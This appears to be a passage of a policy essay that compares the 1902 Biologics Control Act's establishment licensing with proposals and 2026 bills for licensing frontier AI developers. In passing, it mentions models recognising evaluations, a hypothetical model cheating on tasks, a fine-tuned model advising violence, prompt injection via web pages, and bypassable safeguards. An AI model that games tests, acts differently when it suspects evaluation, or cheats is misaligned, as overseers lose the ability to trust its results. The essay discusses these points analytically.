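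They prefer to identify covered companies by their spending. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical person. Ball also used this definition of frontier research in a separate draft statute. The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration, and a law could count spending on computing alone or combine several tests.

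A spending trigger should need fewer updates than a computing threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models. It also exempts start-ups and lets a government with few technical experts concentrate on a handful of firms.

Regulating the company also avoids deciding when an altered model is a new one, which was one of Carpenter and Ezell's worries about approval. A model-based disclosure law requires a report for each new model, but developers constantly adjust and combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

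They propose who should be covered but do not endorse a licence. They describe possible duties ranging from disclosure, to risk plans and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to rules like those for nuclear power plants, which need a licence for each site and face continuous inspection. Only the nuclear model resembles the 1902 Act, and they take no position on it. They say they might disagree with each other about how strict the rules should be.

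### Objections to a spending trigger

A company could try to escape regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick before. Banking law, for example, has tests for whether companies are under common control. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few firms work at the frontier. This seems right for companies a regulator already knows about.

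Small firms with dangerous models are a more serious problem. If models that can help someone make a biological weapon become cheap to develop, companies well behind the frontier will have them, and a rule based on spending will not cover those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may then be inadequate, but argue that it would still be necessary because the largest developers would continue to create new kinds of risk that someone has to investigate. For the remaining firms, they say, "we do not have any very good answer". A second set of entity-based rules might work if there were few enough of these firms. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure resistant to attack.

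Their argument against computing thresholds also applies, to some extent, to their own trigger. They expect that better methods could make powerful models cheaper to train. If so, a company might build a frontier model while spending well under $1 billion, and another might spend far more and produce nothing remarkable. A company's total research budget is probably harder to shrink than the cost of one training run, so the trigger may last longer than a computing threshold, but it is still a proxy, and legislators would have to revise it.

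### Banks, medicines and the 1902 Act

The paper takes its precedents mostly from finance and insurance. Governments supervise the whole bank because its failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with medicines. They write that drug law applies to individual products, and that a drug already shipped does not usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later.

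This is a fair description of modern drug approval, but under the 1902 Act Congress began by licensing the manufacturing establishment. The safety of each new batch depended on how carefully the maker worked that month, as in St. Louis. In that respect, early biologics were more like the paper's example of banks than its example of drugs. The later history is less helpful to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because officials found the establishment licence insufficient and added product licences and tests.

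Their paper does not mention the Act, and nobody else appears to have developed an argument from it for licensing AI companies.

### State laws that require disclosure

While researchers debated licensing, governments mostly chose disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes OpenAI's early support for licensing and a later consensus around safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a developer will assess and limit serious risks.

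California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a company to hold a licence or get a model approved. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets the state seek fines from a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework or follow it, but the state cannot revoke the developer's licence because the law does not require one.

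The state laws combine the two kinds of trigger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a company becomes a frontier developer by training a sufficiently large model, and that the states use revenue only to identify "large frontier developers", which have heavier duties. California sets the revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, took a similar approach. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, offer voluntary federal testing of models, and block state laws on AI model development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said this did not justify overriding the states, according to a news story on ArcaMax.

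### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Formally, these reviews are neither licences nor approvals.

People disagree about whether the administration's review is voluntary in practice, and critics call it de facto licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, developers are treating a voluntary review as a condition of release, as serum manufacturers did when the Public Health Service asked to clear their batches in 1917.

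The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

In early December 2026, Congress was discussing three bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what a developer must do before releasing a model.

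The FRONTIER Act is the closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported its introduction in the House on July 23. That version, set out in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), divides developers into tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
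| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pass through a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Give an outside verification organization continuing access to its records and models |

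The spending totals include affiliated companies, so a developer could not use subsidiaries to avoid the law. The $1 billion is counted over three years, so the bill would reach smaller developers than Ball and Ramakrishnan's example would. But the bill would cover only companies that had trained a model above the computing threshold, so a developer whose models all resembled o1-mini could spend billions and remain exempt.

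Developers would register, but the summary mentions no power to refuse or revoke a registration. The government would license only the verification organizations, which would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because developers would hire their own verifiers, leniency is an obvious danger, and the bill calls for a yearly report to Congress on whether these organizations are independent of the industry.

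The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. The July version would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops that provision. The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards, so apart from the suspension power, FRONTIER remains mainly a disclosure and auditing bill.

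Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on December 3, would go much further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would carry out the evaluations. This is approval regulation, and its licence is closer to the product licence that the Public Health Service later developed than to the licence Congress wrote into the 1902 Act.

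The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Jacobs defended it by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally, much as the Public Health Service stationed a scientist in each polio vaccine plant in 1955. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would therefore work much like an approval law, even if it does not call the result a licence.

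The draft also contains the most direct controls on the company. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, or how many resources the developer puts into building them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These rules would address some of the internal risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, which no test of a finished model could do. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

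## The 1902 licence applied to an AI developer

A hypothetical company spends $2 billion a year on AI research. It sells access to a large model that runs on its own servers, and it has published a small model that anyone can download. A third model, never released, writes code for its researchers. The company spends twice the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, so a law like theirs would cover it whatever its models could do. Suppose it also had to go through the 1903 licensing cycle.

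### From application to recall

The company would start by applying for a licence. Vaccine inspectors could learn a lot by walking through a plant, but an AI regulator would also need a written description of the models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registry that could collect one. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used to train each advanced model, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet any standard. Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI, although China had one for algorithms and chatbots. The nearest American counterpart is the safety framework that state laws require large developers to publish. The hypothetical company might be exempt in California, where the requirement depends on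 a developer's revenue and the size of its models, not on its spending.

Inspectors would then visit the offices and data centres. They could check how the company vets its staff, whether it ran the tests it described, and who can copy the large model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. No American official appears to have a general right to make such visits. The closest substitute is the outside auditor that the administration's task force has told frontier developers to hire.

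The licence would last a year. The United States has no AI licence, and the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. A year is also a long time in AI development. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini a few months after the full-size o1, which it matched in mathematics and coding. A small model that seemed harmless at one renewal could have a much more capable successor well before the next.

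Between renewals, the Public Health Service bought medicines on the open market and tested them. A regulator could likewise pay for access to the large model and download the small one. Britain already does part of this. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But a tester learns less from buying access to a model than from buying a bottle of serum. Hadfield points out that researchers can take most products apart and use public science to predict how they will perform, while outsiders cannot reproduce the most advanced models. The company could also alter the large model the day after the test, and the internal model is not for sale.

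If a sample failed, the company would have fifteen days to correct the fault. It might add a filter in that time, but retraining can cause new problems. Hadfield cites an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure code then advised users to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. A retrained model would therefore need a full new round of tests. The nearest existing penalty is the fine that California can seek from a developer that breaks its own safety framework.

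After sixty days, the company could lose its licence. Because a 1902 licence covered the whole establishment, revoking it over the small model would also shut down the large one. A regulator might hesitate to do that if many businesses relied on the large model, and the company would know it. Hadfield's registry would let the government suspend one model at a time. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps every time their software sent it a request, so a suspension could quickly halt its use. Nobody has yet built such a system for the United States.

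The company could recall the large model more easily than a manufacturer could recall a product in 1905, because it could switch the model off on its own servers. It could not recall the small model, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep and copy them. The regulator could publish a warning, as the Public Health Service could with batch numbers after 1919, but anyone who wanted the model for a harmful purpose would ignore it.

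Another gap is that the 1902 duty applied only to sales. A company that kept all its models to itself, or gave them away as St. Louis gave away its serum, would need no licence. The hypothetical company would need one only because it sells access to the large model. Yet its internal model could be the most important one to inspect, because it helps to build other models and a flaw in it could spread to them. A spending trigger would close this gap, because it covers a developer whether or not it sells anything.

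### What an inspector could check

The safety of both serum and AI depends partly on what the maker keeps doing. The horse in St. Louis fell ill weeks after giving good serum. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model, such as hiding instructions in a web page it will read. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes the continuing work as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

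An inspector can check whether a company does this work without first deciding how safe a model must be. Incident files show whether anyone investigated a complaint, and access records show who copied the weights. In St. Louis, an inspector who arrived in time and asked for the guinea pig results on the September serum would have found none.

Such checks are useful only if the practices make the product safer. By 1902 bacteriologists had good reason to believe that clean stables and sterile equipment reduced contamination. In AI, limits on who can copy a file probably work much as they do at a bank, but nobody can be as confident about which training methods make a model trustworthy. An inspection could therefore reveal more about the risk of theft or sabotage than about how a model will behave. Even for medicines, where the science was better, inspection did not guarantee safety, since Cutter's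 plant had passed.

### Tests that a model can recognize

When the Hygienic Laboratory tested a batch of antitoxin, it knew to check whether the serum was strong enough to protect a guinea pig. The serum's behaviour could not depend on whether someone was testing it.

AI researchers disagree even about what the main hazards are. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, think AI threatens human existence, but LeCun thinks this is ridiculous. Some models can also recognize a test, and their written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the task may be an evaluation.

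Such a remark makes a good result weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The polio vaccine tests of 1955 also missed dangers, and the Public Health Service could improve them by requiring better sampling and more tests. Repeating an AI test, however, would not help much if the model recognized it every time.

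Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, because a model doing real work should be less likely to treat the task as a test. The company has those records but a regulator that only buys access to the model does not, which is a good reason to inspect the developer as well as its products.

### One company, very different models

Customers could learn little about a particular model from a company licence if the company's models differed widely. Suppose the hypothetical company's large model cheated on one task in a hundred and its small model cheated on half. Both would come from the same licensed developer. Such a difference is possible because further training can change how a model behaves, as the experiment with insecure code showed.

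The developer does make some difference. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested had safeguards that could be bypassed, but protection varied across companies. Still, an inspector who approved of the hypothetical company's general practices would not learn from them that its small model cheated far more often than its large one.

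A licence could deal with this by requiring the company to test every model, as the 1906 rule required manufacturers to test every batch of smallpox vaccine. The hypothetical company would test all three of its models, including the internal one, and keep the results for inspectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar approach for model specs, documents that state how a model is supposed to behave. Under their approach, a company could divide its systems into models however it liked, as long as an up-to-date spec covered each model it offered to the public.

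This is a good answer if the company only has to test its models and report the results. If the regulator can also block a model because of its results, the licence becomes a form of approval regulation and again raises the difficulties that Carpenter and Ezell described. The Public Health Service took decades to move from inspecting manufacturers to judging whether their products worked. An AI regulator that learned a model had cheated on half its tasks would probably face pressure to act much sooner.

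### Large firms and the value of a licence

Critics of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, said that compliance costs would hurt start-ups most and strengthen the largest companies. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes this objection and offers the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 as a precedent. The largest meatpackers at first opposed federal inspection. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged public trust in their products, they came to support it, provided that taxpayers paid for it, and compliance costs then burdened their smaller competitors. The note relies partly on the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued that regulation in this period generally favoured big business. Parke-Davis's 1902 letter welcoming strict rules is consistent with that argument.

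The 1902 Act made no exception for size, so a doctor with a small vaccine farm needed the same licence as Parke-Davis to sell across state lines. An AI licensing law could avoid much of this problem with a high spending threshold. A threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would exempt nearly all start-ups. But a law that spares small firms will probably miss some powerful models. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, reportedly cost about $6.3 million to train, and on one test of general ability it outscored leading models that were only a few months older. This does not prove that DeepSeek would have been exempt, because a developer's yearly research budget is much larger than the cost of one training run.

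The threshold would do less to stop a licence from looking like a government endorsement. In 1910 the director of the Hygienic Laboratory had to warn doctors that a licensed product "may have little or no therapeutic value". A hospital choosing an AI system might prefer a licensed developer to a start-up that was simply too small to need a licence. The 1902 Act made this problem worse by requiring the licence number on every package. An AI law could forbid companies to advertise their licences, but that would be hard to combine with Hadfield's system, because buyers would need to know which models they could legally use.

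### Powers a modern agency could not assume

The Public Health Service acquired many of its powers without new legislation, by interpreting the 1902 Act broadly or by asking companies to cooperate. An agency can still ask for cooperation, as the administration does with its voluntary reviews of new models, but it would have much more trouble turning the request into a binding rule.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour restrictions on dangerous AI and examine which ones would survive in court. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to regulate a matter of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing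 would raise a major question, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

The Public Health Service moved from licensing companies to licensing products on its own authority. An AI agency that did the same under a law as vague as the 1902 Act would probably lose in court. The statute would have to make clear that the agency could, for example, restrict the release of a model, though Congress would not have to list every rule in advance.

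Even an agency with clear authority would work slowly. A White House office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process. An exemption would help the agency keep up with new models, but smaller companies would lose a chance to object to rules that favoured larger ones.

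The company could also challenge the loss of its licence under the constitutional right to due process. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. An AI developer could demand a similar hearing. But the government may act before holding a hearing when the public is in immediate danger, as the Court held in a 1908 case about the seizure of diseased food in Chicago.

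Yearly renewal would make it easier for the government to end a company's licence. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided that a professor with a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university chose not to renew it. Mark and Scher conclude that licences should expire unless renewed, because an indefinite licence would give the company a stronger claim to keep it.

How courts would apply the First Amendment is harder to predict, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms people write and the text people produce with models, but probably not the weights. If the First Amendment did apply, a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The agency would then generally have to follow clear standards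 and decide promptly, a company could appeal to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. In 1917 the Public Health Service indefinitely postponed a typhus vaccine licence, which would not meet those conditions.

Rules about security, staff and records affect speech much less than rules about what a model may write. An establishment licence should therefore be easier to defend in court than approval of each model. But if the government revoked the licence, the company could not release any model, and a court would probably examine that decision as closely as a refusal to approve a single model.
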